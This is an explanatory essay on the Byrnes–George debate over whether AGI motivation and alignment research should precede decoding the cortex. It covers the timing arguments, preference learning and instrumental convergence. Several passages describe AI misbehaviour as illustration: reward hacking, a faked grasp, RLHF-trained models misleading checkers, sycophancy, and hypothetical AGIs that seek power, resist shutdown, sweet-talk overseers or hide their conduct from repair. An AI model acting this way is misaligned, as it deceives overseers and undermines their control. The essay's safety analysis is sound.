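# Should AGI safety work wait for the architecture? Steven Byrnes's reply to Dileep George

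## The two researchers and what they agree on

Dileep George and Steven Byrnes both expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to work much as the human brain does. In their exchange, AGI means a machine that can do innovative science, or found and run a company, without people directing each step. George wants to discover the brain's learning algorithm and build machines that run it, but Byrnes thinks someone should first find out how to give such machines motives that are safe for people.

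In the podcast episode *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, The Trajectory's host Daniel Faggella interviewed George, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, about the future he would like AI to lead to. George suggested that people would notice problems and adapt to them as AGI gradually develops. Byrnes replied in July 2024, soon after the interview, with a post titled "Response to Dileep George: AGI safety warrants planning ahead". He wrote it for George and anyone who thinks along similar lines.

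Byrnes wants researchers to solve the technical alignment problem before they find the architecture that would let an AGI build and consult a powerful world model. The technical alignment problem is how to build an AGI whose motivations are reliably docile (it accepts human direction) or prosocial (it cares about people). An AI system's architecture is the set of data structures and learning rules with which it builds and uses its knowledge. A world model is the picture of the world that the system learns this way and can search to find out how things are and what an action would lead to.

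### Two careers, one institute

George has spent two decades on brain-inspired AI. In 2005, while a doctoral student at Stanford, he co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins, where he helped develop Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a theory of how the neocortex learns and reasons. He left in 2010 to start Vicarious with D. Scott Phoenix. Vicarious became known for software that learned from few examples to break text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Alphabet bought the company in 2022. According to George's website, the robotics business went to Alphabet's subsidiary Intrinsic and the research team went to DeepMind.

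In February 2026 he moved again, becoming Head of AI at the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation. Its co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, promised more than a billion dollars over the coming decade. George's group is to build AI systems that learn as humans do, alongside a neuroscience group under Doris Tsao that studies how the brain does this. McCaleb also committed the work to open science, because he thinks AGI will go better if insights are shared than if one group keeps them to itself.

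In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes describes himself as a physicist who took up AGI safety as a hobby around 2018 or 2019. He began to wonder what would happen if AGI turned out to run on the same principles as the brain, and taught himself neuroscience to find out. A grant let him do this full time from 2021, and Astera hired him around 2022. As of April 2026, his profile on the forum LessWrong still listed him as a Research Fellow at Astera. The institute has lately also been paying George to find the brain's learning algorithm, which Byrnes would prefer that nobody find yet.

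### The shared picture of the brain

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, takes part in seeing, moving, speaking and reasoning. George and Byrnes think that a single learning algorithm, largely the same from region to region, does all of these jobs, a hypothesis known as the common cortical algorithm. Byrnes grants that regions of the cortex differ in known ways, but he likens the differences to settings on one algorithm. He also says the idea used to surprise people but no longer does, because everyone has now watched one scaled-up algorithm learn to do many things.

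Byrnes splits the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem is mainly the cortex, along with areas such as the striatum and cerebellum, and he estimates that it makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. It starts out more or less random and becomes useful through experience, and he argues that a newborn's cortex does very little. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it supplies reactions nobody has to learn, such as goosebumps in the cold, hunger, and how bad a stubbed toe feels. Byrnes told the Future of Life Institute's host that it resembles the "business logic" in a company's software, the many specific rules about which form goes to which client.

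George speaks instead of a "new brain" and an "old brain", terms that Byrnes presumes he got from Hawkins. Byrnes has complaints about these terms but thinks his own picture of the brain is similar to George's. Both conclude that the cortex's algorithm is probably the missing ingredient of AGI.

Plenty of scientists would reject this. Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who think that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex, so that it does not learn from scratch. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program are on that side too. Byrnes says George and Hawkins would "probably" endorse most of his own view. If the modular camp is right, there may be no single algorithm for George to find, and Byrnes would need to restate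 his worry about someone finding it.

The two also agree about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained mainly to predict text. In 2024 neither expected LLMs to become AI that does innovative science or runs a company by itself. George had argued this by analogy in *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI* (2023). He compared LLMs to airships, and the companies that build them to the large, successful zeppelin firms of the early 1900s. He cast himself and a few others as the Wright brothers, whose contraption performs much worse for now but will win in the end. A reader on Numenta's forum summed up the airship approach as scaling up and adding power without caring much how natural flight works. To show that an old technology can look impressive long after its replacement exists, George points out that 1937, a famous date in airship history, came more than thirty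 years after the invention of heavier-than-air flight.

Byrnes likes the comparison too, but elsewhere he has used it in a way that allows for surprises. Someone guessing in 1870 how humans would fly could have bet on copying birds, improving balloons or something else. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but left out the flapping, used propellers as airships did, and invented the rest. Similarly, AGI could draw heavily on the brain and still include LLM components.

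### What Byrnes assumes, and how sure he is

In the post, Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean the kind of AGI to expect "if Dileep is right about everything". He does not defend that assumption, because his intended reader already believes it. In reply to a comment on the post, he specifies that AGI will be an algorithm that does not involve LLMs, and that human researchers, rather than future LLMs, will invent it. Anyone who thinks developers already know how to make AI behave by training chatbots on human feedback is therefore talking about a different kind of system.

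Byrnes asks George to change the order of his research for the sake of differential intellectual progress, which means advancing the knowledge that makes a technology safe ahead of the knowledge that makes it powerful. He is not asking for regulation. He complains that people hear any mention of AGI safety as an argument for or against government rules on large training runs, the huge computations that produce new models. At least for now, he is as unenthusiastic about such rules as George is.

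The commenter who drew out the conditions argued only that nobody could know, in 2024, that LLMs won't reach AGI. If developers trained an LLM with 10^29 arithmetical operations, thousands of times what went into the best models of the day, the result might be clunky and bad at many things, but still just good enough to develop a better architecture within another year or two. The commenter imagined software around the model that could train a new version whenever the old one ran into trouble, or have the model write problems and solutions for training its successor. This would be a wasteful way to imitate a better algorithm, but it might be affordable. The commenter could find no argument strong enough to rule it out.

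Byrnes did not really contest this. He said that the question of whether LLMs scale to AGI takes over too many conversations, and that he wanted to discuss the scenario in which they don't. He finds that many alignment researchers give that scenario more than a 10 percent chance, even when they don't think it the most likely, and 10 percent is enough to justify planning for it. He also distinguished himself from the confident sceptics, among whom he named George, Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Gary Marcus. He predicted that LLMs would level off before they transform the world, but added, "well, who knows, I guess. Shrug."

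He says little about his reasons. On the podcast he explained that sharing his ideas about the limits of LLMs would be pointless if they are wrong and might help someone build AGI sooner if they are right. This policy is coherent, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

### The premise in 2026

The doubt about LLMs was a forecast, and evidence from the past year weighs against it. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning" that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of the prime numbers that was long perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, OpenAI published figures on its own research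 in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier". In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models.

How strongly this counts against George and Byrnes depends on what kind of system did the work. OpenAI builds its agents on LLMs, with much further training, and the model behind the Erdős result very likely belongs to the same family, so those two cases are direct evidence about the forecast. The Riemann proof is evidence to the extent that an LLM produced it. But settling an eighty-year-old question is "innovative science" in the ordinary sense, and someone who said in 2024 that LLMs would never do such a thing was wrong.

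Some people in the industry go further and say AGI has already arrived. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that claim by OpenAI's president in September, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, agreed with him. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also reports the result closest to what George and Byrnes care about, which comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions and has to work out the goal, model how the environment works and plan. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, so an LLM can evidently build a small world model on the fly.

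Early in 2026, in the *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes proposed a different bar, which was to found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human intervention. He wrote that LLMs fell "wildly, comically short". He also guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, but added that it might come earlier or later.

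Byrnes gave part of his reasoning in March, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). An LLM's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model can take notes and consult documents, but Byrnes doubts that it can build deep new understanding that way. He predicts that an LLM trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, then given the textbooks, could not push the subject forward. Every sentence would rest on concepts it lacks, and it would read its own notes with the same weights each time. A human student would be lost at first too, but her brain would change as she read. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment.

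The results in mathematics don't refute this narrower claim, because a model could settle an old conjecture by combining ideas already in its training data. Byrnes made a similar point in the discussion under the March post, saying that mathematicians seem to agree that LLMs have not produced useful new conceptual frames. Whether the Riemann proof introduced such a frame now matters a good deal to his case. He also told readers not to conclude from his argument that LLMs can't reach superintelligence.

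On December 4, Byrnes (2026) repeated in *My AGI safety research* that the algorithm centred on the cortex is different from LLMs and more powerful. He copied the passage from the previous year's review with minor updates, so it shows that he has kept his view but is hardly a response to the year's results.

George's position is harder to date. On Bluesky, he shared a remark he had made at a workshop on language models, that they understand "in a way that's very different from how humans understand". He has also enjoyed using them, and reported that having an AI write his code felt "magical" at times, provided one can settle for good enough. The fullest recent statement from his side is McCaleb's announcement, in which McCaleb faults current systems for weak long-range planning, for needing too much data and for not learning continuously from experience. The wording is McCaleb's, but George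 took the job of fixing these problems.

If LLM-based systems become AGI, the post's scenario does not apply as stated, and Byrnes's warning to George would concern only brain-like AGI, which might come later or never. Byrnes insists that LLMs and brain-like AGI are profoundly different algorithms and that nobody should infer the safety of one from the other. He grants that LLMs may be easier to align because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text.

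LLMs might also fall short of AGI themselves but still invent it, as the commenter imagined in 2024. A participant in the March discussion made the related argument that automating AI research may not require new concepts as deep as linear algebra, because so many improvements are possible with ideas the field already has. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system discovered something like the common cortical algorithm, the result could be the kind of AGI that Byrnes fears, with the same unsolved alignment problem. His request to George assumes that human researchers control the order of discovery, but in that case they might not.

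## The case for building first and adapting

George accepts that AI brings risks as well as benefits, but he expects the risks to appear during development, while people can still deal with them. He has been saying so for about ten years, mostly in short articles and interviews. Other writers have worked out more fully when it is better to start safety work early and when it is better to wait.

### What George has said

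Faggella's interview with George came out in May 2024, two months before Byrnes's reply. George told him that "we are building this for the service of humanity". He said people could build AGI in a way that makes them obsolete, but "I don't see the reason to, and I don't want to". In two passages, about 35 and 65 minutes in, George argued, by Byrnes's summary, that people will notice problems and adapt. Byrnes also noticed that George kept returning to the point that AGI won't develop infinitely fast.

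George had made a longer version of the argument while he was at Vicarious, in the World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all* (2016). He wrote that the AI of the day, such as Siri and self-driving cars, was at the level of our reptilian ancestors. He expected human-level AI to take teams of scientists many years, with each step a milestone. Developers would probably share and celebrate milestones such as a robot that could treat Ebola patients or clean up nuclear waste at Fukushima, so the public would see AGI coming.

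George also discussed a popular scenario in which someone asks a robot to mop up a spill and it goes on to dry out the oceans. He thought it very unlikely that a robot could be smart enough to find a way to do this but not smart enough to understand why it would be a problem. In his view, researchers would have to solve common sense before they reached even the first level of AI. This is a reasonable answer to the story as told, but it covers only what the robot understands, and a robot could know exactly why people want to keep the oceans and still not care.

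The article is also where George comes closest to a stronger thesis, that safety work is premature until someone knows the architecture. He wrote that it may seem urgent to control AI, but that "a lot more research - and many more steps - are needed first". This is a claim about when control becomes urgent, and it leaves open whether studying the problem beforehand is useful. In the same article he mentioned that Vicarious had contributed to an open letter and a research document on work that could help along the way, including algorithms for verifying software. He later signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference and whose signatories agree that people should plan for and reduce catastrophic risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact. He probably would not have signed if he thought all such planning was premature.

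Byrnes could not recall ever seeing George discuss what would motivate an AGI, so he listed seven positions George might hold and answered each. One is that the way to give an AGI good motives will become obvious once people know more about how its algorithm works. Another is that people can deal with the problem when it arises. Either would be a reason to wait, but Byrnes, not George, proposed them, and George does not seem to have replied publicly to the post.

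George has kept writing about risk in general. He wrote an opinion piece for the Washington Post on the path to AGI, *Killer Robots? Superintelligence? Let's Not Get Ahead of Ourselves*, which Vicarious's website lists under February 2020. Some time after early November 2025, he posted on Bluesky about his new blog post on "the risks of *not* building AGI". Its address begins with "if no one", apparently a play on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The worry about not building AGI fits what he wrote in 2016, when he hoped superintelligent AGI would help with climate change and cure diseases.

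### When early work pays off

Someone who works on the safety of a machine before anyone knows its design may be solving the wrong problem. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this nearsightedness: the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, and the more likely it is that work on it will be misdirected. People who start later know more and may have the actual system to test.

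But Ord thinks some work is worth more when done early. It is easier to set a field's direction before it has built up momentum, and people who recruit and train others early get more done in the long run. Some research also has what he calls serial depth, meaning each step has to wait for the one before, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. In 2014 he advised concentrating for the next decade on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for later decades. That decade ended in 2024, the year of George's interview, so by Ord's timetable researchers should now be turning to specific risks.

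The economist Robin Hanson made a stronger case for waiting in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). "Foom" is his and Yudkowsky's word for a takeoff in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can respond. Hanson argued that this scenario was still the main reason to work on AI risk so early, but he thought it was unlikely. Without a foom, many firms would build many systems, their owners would see them fail in ordinary ways, and people who knew the systems would be better placed to fix them. Hanson would therefore wait if development followed George's slow, public series of milestones.

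Hanson's condition is too strict, though. Waiting for the problems to appear is a mistake if the safety research takes longer than the warning people get. If the research takes twenty years and the problems become visible ten years before they become dangerous, people who wait will start too late, even though nothing sudden has happened. So George needs progress to be gradual, and he also needs people to be able to solve the safety problem fairly quickly once they can see it. Nothing he has published explains why they could. Byrnes doubts that they could, and he also doubts that the warning would be long.

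The other half of the case is the harm done by delay. If AGI could cure diseases, people will die in every year that it comes late. This is a serious argument against stopping AI research altogether, but Byrnes asks only for a change in the order of research. The harm from that change depends on how much it delays AGI and on what other AI can do in the meantime. The more science LLMs can do, the less the world loses by waiting for a brain-like system. George expects LLMs to fall short, so he would expect the delay to do more harm.

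In another discussion, a commenter gave Byrnes an engineer's version of the argument. The first versions of nearly every technology, he or she said, had crippling and often lethal flaws, however long people had studied it beforehand, and developers learn an immense amount by building and testing. Byrnes offered Enrico Fermi as a counterexample. Fermi came up with control rods before he built the first nuclear reactor, and they worked as designed. The commenter replied that getting from the idea to a working rod was probably more than 99 percent of the labour.

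Byrnes conceded that he would not be too surprised if 90 percent of the useful hours of AGI safety work came at the very end, when people already have the dangerous algorithms to experiment on. He calls this work "Endgame Safety" and expects it to be a frantic rush whether AGI comes in five years or fifty. The remaining work, though, is largely conceptual and can take a long time however many people join in. He also thought the comparison with Fermi made AI safety look further along than it is. A closer match would be a Fermi who wants a rod that absorbs neutrons but knows of no material that does, while another team publishes better and better ways to purify uranium. That team might say it was helping, since Fermi would soon have a live reactor to test his rods in, but he already knows what he is stuck on and needs time to work on it.

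The commenter thought the necessary tools already existed. In a self-driving car, a simple controller monitors the sophisticated one and brakes if the sophisticated one reports an error. The commenter proposed putting several such layers around an AI system, so that whenever it met a situation unlike its training, a simpler and more predictable system would take over and shut it down safely. For example, a factory robot that went outdoors would detect unfamiliar surroundings and stop within a few feet of the door. Byrnes answered that this had no hope of addressing the hardest problems, but he didn't want to spend the time explaining why. The commenter reasonably objected that if a plan already in use was going to fail, people needed to know its main flaw. One likely flaw is that a system that plans well could do harm in situations that look entirely familiar.

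### Studying the brain as safety research

George's new employer, Astera, offers a different reason to build first, which is that the research itself contributes to safety. Its *AI Safety* argues that some paths to advanced AI are probably safer than others. If researchers found that a particular brain-like approach was much more or less risky than the alternatives, this could steer AI progress around the world. Astera also thinks that people need to understand intelligence more deeply before they can build reliable tools to monitor and steer it. Its largest safety project, Simplex, looks for the geometric structures in which artificial and biological networks organise information.

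McCaleb goes further and expects systems based on the brain to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". He told Forbes, in *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), that if AI works more like a brain "there's a better chance we can understand it". The reporter paraphrases George as hoping for architectures that are more efficient, transparent and controllable than today's, which is the closest thing to a safety argument for his current project that anyone has attributed to him.

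His earlier research gives this hope some support. George and his colleagues developed the clone-structured cognitive graph, a model of how the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, maps its surroundings. The model takes in a stream of sensations and learns a graph of places and the moves that connect them, even though many of the sensations are ambiguous because different spots in a room can look the same. After the model has explored a room, a researcher can draw the graph and recognise the floor plan, which is easier than interpreting an LLM's weights.

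It's unclear how well this would work for AGI, whose graph would be vastly larger and mostly about things harder to recognise than rooms. Neuroscientists can't scan a stranger's brain and tell what they intend. A readable world model would also show what a system believes, but safety depends mostly on what it wants. McCaleb listed motivation among the things missing from the technology behind today's LLMs, so presumably someone at Astera will have to work on it. Byrnes thinks studying the cortex will hardly help with motivation.

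Another problem with building first is that researchers may have to find a brain-like algorithm before they can learn that it is unusually dangerous. Astera says it weighs possible harms before releasing code or publishing results, but it is also committed to open science. The institute has not explained what it would do if George's group succeeded and the result looked unsafe.

### What early safety research achieved

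The best-known safety method that came before modern LLMs is learning from human preferences. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train an agent on a goal that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of video clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward predictor, to give each moment a score that would account for these choices. If the scores in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model takes the probability that the person prefers the first clip to be

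e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Meanwhile, the agent practised getting high scores from the predictor, and the person went on comparing new clips of what it did.

The team tested this on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari agents had 5,500 comparisons each and did less well overall, and the one playing Q*bert never got past the first level. People had to judge less than one percent of what the agents did. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, using about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

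None of this involved a language model. The paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's LLMs, appeared in the same month. Five years later OpenAI used preference learning to train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Preference learning then became a standard part of training chatbots. So researchers can devise a useful safety technique before they know which architecture it will be used on.

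The method's main weakness, that it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, was also visible from the start. In one of OpenAI's early trials, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that preference training made a model's wrong answers more convincing. People checking the answers accepted wrong ones about 24 percentage points more often on a reading test and 18 points more often on programming problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. McCaleb, who has a rival approach to promote, wrote in February 2026 that nobody yet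 knows how to keep a system's goals aligned in circumstances it wasn't trained for. Researchers have known about the method's weakness for years and have done a great deal of work on real systems, but they have not fixed it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, didn't know what AGI would look like, so in the 2010s they looked for problems that would arise in any design. Soares compared this approach to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess, which came decades before any machine could beat the world champion. Similarly, if nobody could say how to build a safe AGI even with unlimited computing power, people were still confused about the problem itself.

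This produced some real mathematics. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet, though the procedure is far too slow to use. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues tried to write down goals for an agent that would let people switch it off, and found a flaw in every proposal they considered. Researchers still use the term "corrigibility", but developers all train their models with preference learning, and none uses a method from this programme. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it thought alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and shifted its main effort to policy and public communication. It parted with its theoretical research team later that year.

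Someone who favours waiting could cite MIRI's record as an example of work done too far from any real machine. MIRI says the problem is very hard and the time too short, which is if anything a reason to have started sooner. The record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Preference learning is a more useful comparison. Christiano's team didn't have the architecture that would later matter, but they could test their method on agents that learned from reward and see it fail. That supports George's belief in learning from real systems, but not waiting for the final one. Brain-like AGI, as Byrnes imagines it, would plan with a world model and learn from reward, and researchers can already build small agents that do both. They could start testing ways to shape those agents' motives now, without knowing how the cortex learns.

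## Byrnes's case for working out motivation first

Byrnes wants people to learn how to give a brain-like AGI good motives before they learn how the cortex works, because capable machines would spread quickly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he assumes that once one group has built such a machine, many others could build one within a year or two, whether or not anyone knows how to make it care about people.

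Byrnes calls this order of work differential intellectual progress. The idea comes from differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer. He applies the same rule to knowledge. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the older term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

For neuroscientists, this means working out how social instincts arise in the hypothalamus and brainstem long before working out how the cortex models the world. Byrnes says the field is doing the reverse, putting orders of magnitude more effort into the cortex. The hypothalamus is small, deep and hard to study, and he has noticed that neuroscientists interested in AI are especially likely to prefer the cortex. He would like George to work on motivation, and would be happy for him to return to the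 cortex once that problem is solved.

### How a brain-like AGI would come to want things

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use some form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward and plans with a world model. The world model learns by prediction. Someone who drops a ball and is surprised when it bounces will expect the next one to bounce, but this doesn't make bouncing good or bad. When the planner proposes an action, such as jumping into a lake, the world model predicts that the jumper will get wet and then cold. A learned value function rates that outcome, and the system carries out the highest-rated plans. The reward function then scores what happens, and the system uses that score to correct its ratings.

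A simplified version of the correction is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the situation the system was in, s′ is the one that followed, and V gives the rating of each. The reward received on the way is r, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. δ is how much better things went than the system expected. The system then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

If r = 1, γ = 0.9 and both ratings start at 0, then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so V(s) goes up and the system starts to favour plans that lead to s. If V(s) eventually reaches 1, an unrated situation that leads to s gets a δ of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, even though it brings no reward itself. A child who likes ice cream comes to like the sound of the ice cream van in much the same way.

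If the reward is always 0, however, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so no rating ever changes and no preference forms. Byrnes's example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by planning with a model it had built itself. He says that with a reward function that always returned zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and would not start trying to help the ghosts in Pac-Man. He admits that nobody knows the details of the brain's version, but he thinks people know enough about this family of algorithms to say that kindness won't appear unless something in the design produces it.

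In people, innate drives serve as the reward function. In an AGI, programmers would have to write one, and a small change to it could have very large effects. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes imagines training a program on the board game Othello with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the programmer swaps the signs, the program becomes extremely good at losing instead of winning.

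It's much harder to write a reward function for good character. Byrnes points out that punishing an AI for lying is in practice the same as punishing it for getting caught lying, because the programmers' code can only respond to the lies it detects.

### Why good motives would not come by themselves

Byrnes had heard most of the seven positions he imagined for George from other researchers. Hawkins, George's co-founder at Numenta, comes close to saying that designers can leave motivation out. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he compares intelligence to a map, which can show someone how to reach a place but has no motivation to go there. Byrnes replies that people want AGI to invent scientific paradigms and build factories. He thinks a system will plan ahead and keep trying, as that work requires, only if it wants the result. He also argues that learning depends on motivation, since people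 get good at mathematics partly because they want to think about it. LLMs are a partial counterexample, because they learned a great deal from text that people chose for them. The strength of this part of his reply therefore depends on how justified his doubts are about what LLMs can discover.

Byrnes also disputes Hawkins's suggestion that the neocortex supplies people's better aims, while an ignorant "old brain" supplies greed and the urge to dominate. If that were true, engineers could copy the neocortex and leave out the bad motives. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem are just as involved in generosity and curiosity. He cites findings that some small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus are central to aggression, while others are central to nurturing young and to seeking company after isolation. He expects the same in humans, though the hypothalamus is hard to see in human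 brain scans. He also asks Hawkins to explain, step by step, what computations would lead a cortex to use its intelligence to imagine a better future rather than a worse one.

A more common view, which Byrnes associates with Hawkins, LeCun and Pinker, is that an AGI will resist being switched off only if someone builds that wish into it. This is partly right, since evolution gave animals a fear of death and nobody has to give one to a machine. Byrnes answers with instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to give reasons for the same means. An AGI motivated only by curiosity might notice that people could fail to supply it with enough interesting things to do. It would then have a reason to gain power over its own situation, perhaps by sweet-talking the people in charge. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, which it could work out from its world model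 without any fear of death.

Programs already use methods that nobody intended. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes retells how a student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The program made moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed, and it won by default. This shows how a harmless goal can lead to an unwelcome method, though the program had no model of people or of being shut down.

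Byrnes thinks the danger of power-seeking comes from preferences about the future, especially weeks or more ahead, because an AGI would then have time to benefit from extra power. An AGI with no such preferences might be safe, but he expects it to achieve little and lose out to a rival company's AGI that has them. People manage with a mixture of preferences, caring about future results and about what kind of person they are being now. He thinks an AGI could have a similar mixture, but nobody knows how to produce it.

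LeCun believes he has a solution, which is to build fixed "intrinsic cost" modules into a machine so that it would avoid some outcomes by design. Byrnes thinks this plan would fail. Engineers routinely shape agents with costs and rewards, and when an agent misbehaves they change the code and try again. Byrnes thinks this approach stops working once the agent can foresee the repair and hide what it is doing.

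When someone suggests a reward function, Byrnes asks what would happen if a very capable system maximised it ruthlessly. If the reward comes when a supervisor presses an "approve" button, the system could earn it by being helpful or by kidnapping the supervisor's children. If another trained model provides the reward, the system will probably find strange inputs that the model scores highly by mistake. Byrnes grants that real systems don't maximise perfectly, but he says an inconsistent system that makes mistakes can still be indifferent to whether people live. These examples show what a designer has to rule out, but they don't prove that every design will fail. He compares the project to space travel, which is also terrifying but can be done by people who understand what could go wrong.

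Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argue instead that good motives are part of intelligence. They say that a machine too foolish to understand what people want could hardly run the world, and that nobody would want to use a powerful machine with bad motives. Byrnes agrees that intelligence needs some motives, such as curiosity, but he points to highly capable sociopaths as proof that it doesn't need compassion. He also thinks people would use callous AGIs, because slave owners made money from people who loathed them and were waiting for a chance to revolt. An AGI in a weak position would have good reasons to act kindly, and its owners might not learn whether its kindness was sincere until it became more powerful.

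### Would decoding the cortex reveal the answer?

Byrnes strongly believes that decoding the cortex will basically not help with designing an AGI's motivation, because the innate drives come mainly from elsewhere in the brain. A programmer with a complete description of the cortex's learning algorithm would still have to supply the reward function. The best reason for George to carry on is that the solution may become obvious once he knows how the algorithm works, which Byrnes says "isn't a crazy hypothesis". Engineers usually find a machine easier to control when they understand it, and a plan made beforehand may not fit the real design.

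He adds in the FAQ that researchers have had ruthless agents to experiment on for decades and still haven't found a way to make them kind. This isn't very persuasive, because an agent that plays tic-tac-toe has no concept of a person to be kind to. An AGI would have that concept, and researchers could learn things from it that they couldn't learn from a board-game program.

A stronger objection to separating the drives from the cortex is that a programmer may need to know how the system stores its concepts before writing a drive that responds to them. A drive to care about people has to respond to the thought of a person, which is a pattern inside a world model the system has learned for itself. Nothing in that model is labeled "person" or "suffering". In the discussion under *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes lists the difficulty of finding such concepts among the open problems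 for a rival approach, in which an AI infers what people want.

His introductory series, first published in 2022, treats this as a problem that evolution has already solved. If his acquaintance Rita implies that he is stupid, the remark hurts, even though the genome can't specify in advance which of his neurons will come to represent Rita, let alone her opinion of him. Byrnes thinks the brain produces this reaction using what *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6 Big picture of motivation* calls short-term predictors, circuits that learn to predict a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives.

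He explains the idea with baby geese, which follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching. This is normally their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. He proposes that a crude inborn detector picks out a roughly mother-like shape and sends a teaching signal to one predictor. The predictor learns to respond to whatever patterns are active in the gosling's learned picture of the world at that moment. Learning stops when the critical period ends, and the predictor's output becomes a fixed signal for "mother" that inborn circuits can use to reward staying close. The genome supplies the detector, the predictor and the timing without having to specify how the gosling will represent its mother. Byrnes offers this as practice in thinking about the problem, and says he hasn't read enough of the literature to know if it is right.

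This is a good answer to the claim that drives can't be designed until someone can read the world model. It is weaker on what happens afterwards, because the model keeps learning. One commenter pointed out that a predictor trained on the stored patterns will become less accurate if those patterns shift, which matters a great deal for an AGI that learns fast. Byrnes agreed that this could happen. In the *Notes* he describes the same problem as a dilemma. If the teaching signal continues, new technologies will eventually create situations in which it rewards the wrong thing. If it stops, the AGI's concepts may change until what it was taught no longer has the same meaning. He leans towards letting the signal continue, but finds both options hard to accept.

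The learning algorithm surely affects how quickly the concepts would change, and in what way. Byrnes also now leans towards having programmers search a trained world model for its concepts of human emotions and label them, which would be easier if they knew how the model stored concepts. George's readable maps of rooms might be a small start on learning that. So Byrnes's claim that research on the cortex will basically not help is too strong. But researchers can already study how to find concepts and track them as they change in existing learning systems, and they wouldn't learn which drives to build just from knowing how concepts are stored. Byrnes therefore has a good case for starting work on motivation now, but a weaker one for finishing it before anyone learns more about the cortex.

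The last of his seven positions is to deal with the problem when it arises, which is reasonable only if people will have enough time.

### What his research has produced

Byrnes's most detailed proposal, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), tries to explain how a brain could come to care about someone else's feelings. Inborn detectors send a signal in response to faces, voices and other signs of a person, and a short-term predictor learns to send the same signal at the mere thought of a person. The signal briefly turns attention away from the sensations of one's own body. If the cortex then signals pain or pleasure, the Steering Subsystem can treat it as the other person's.

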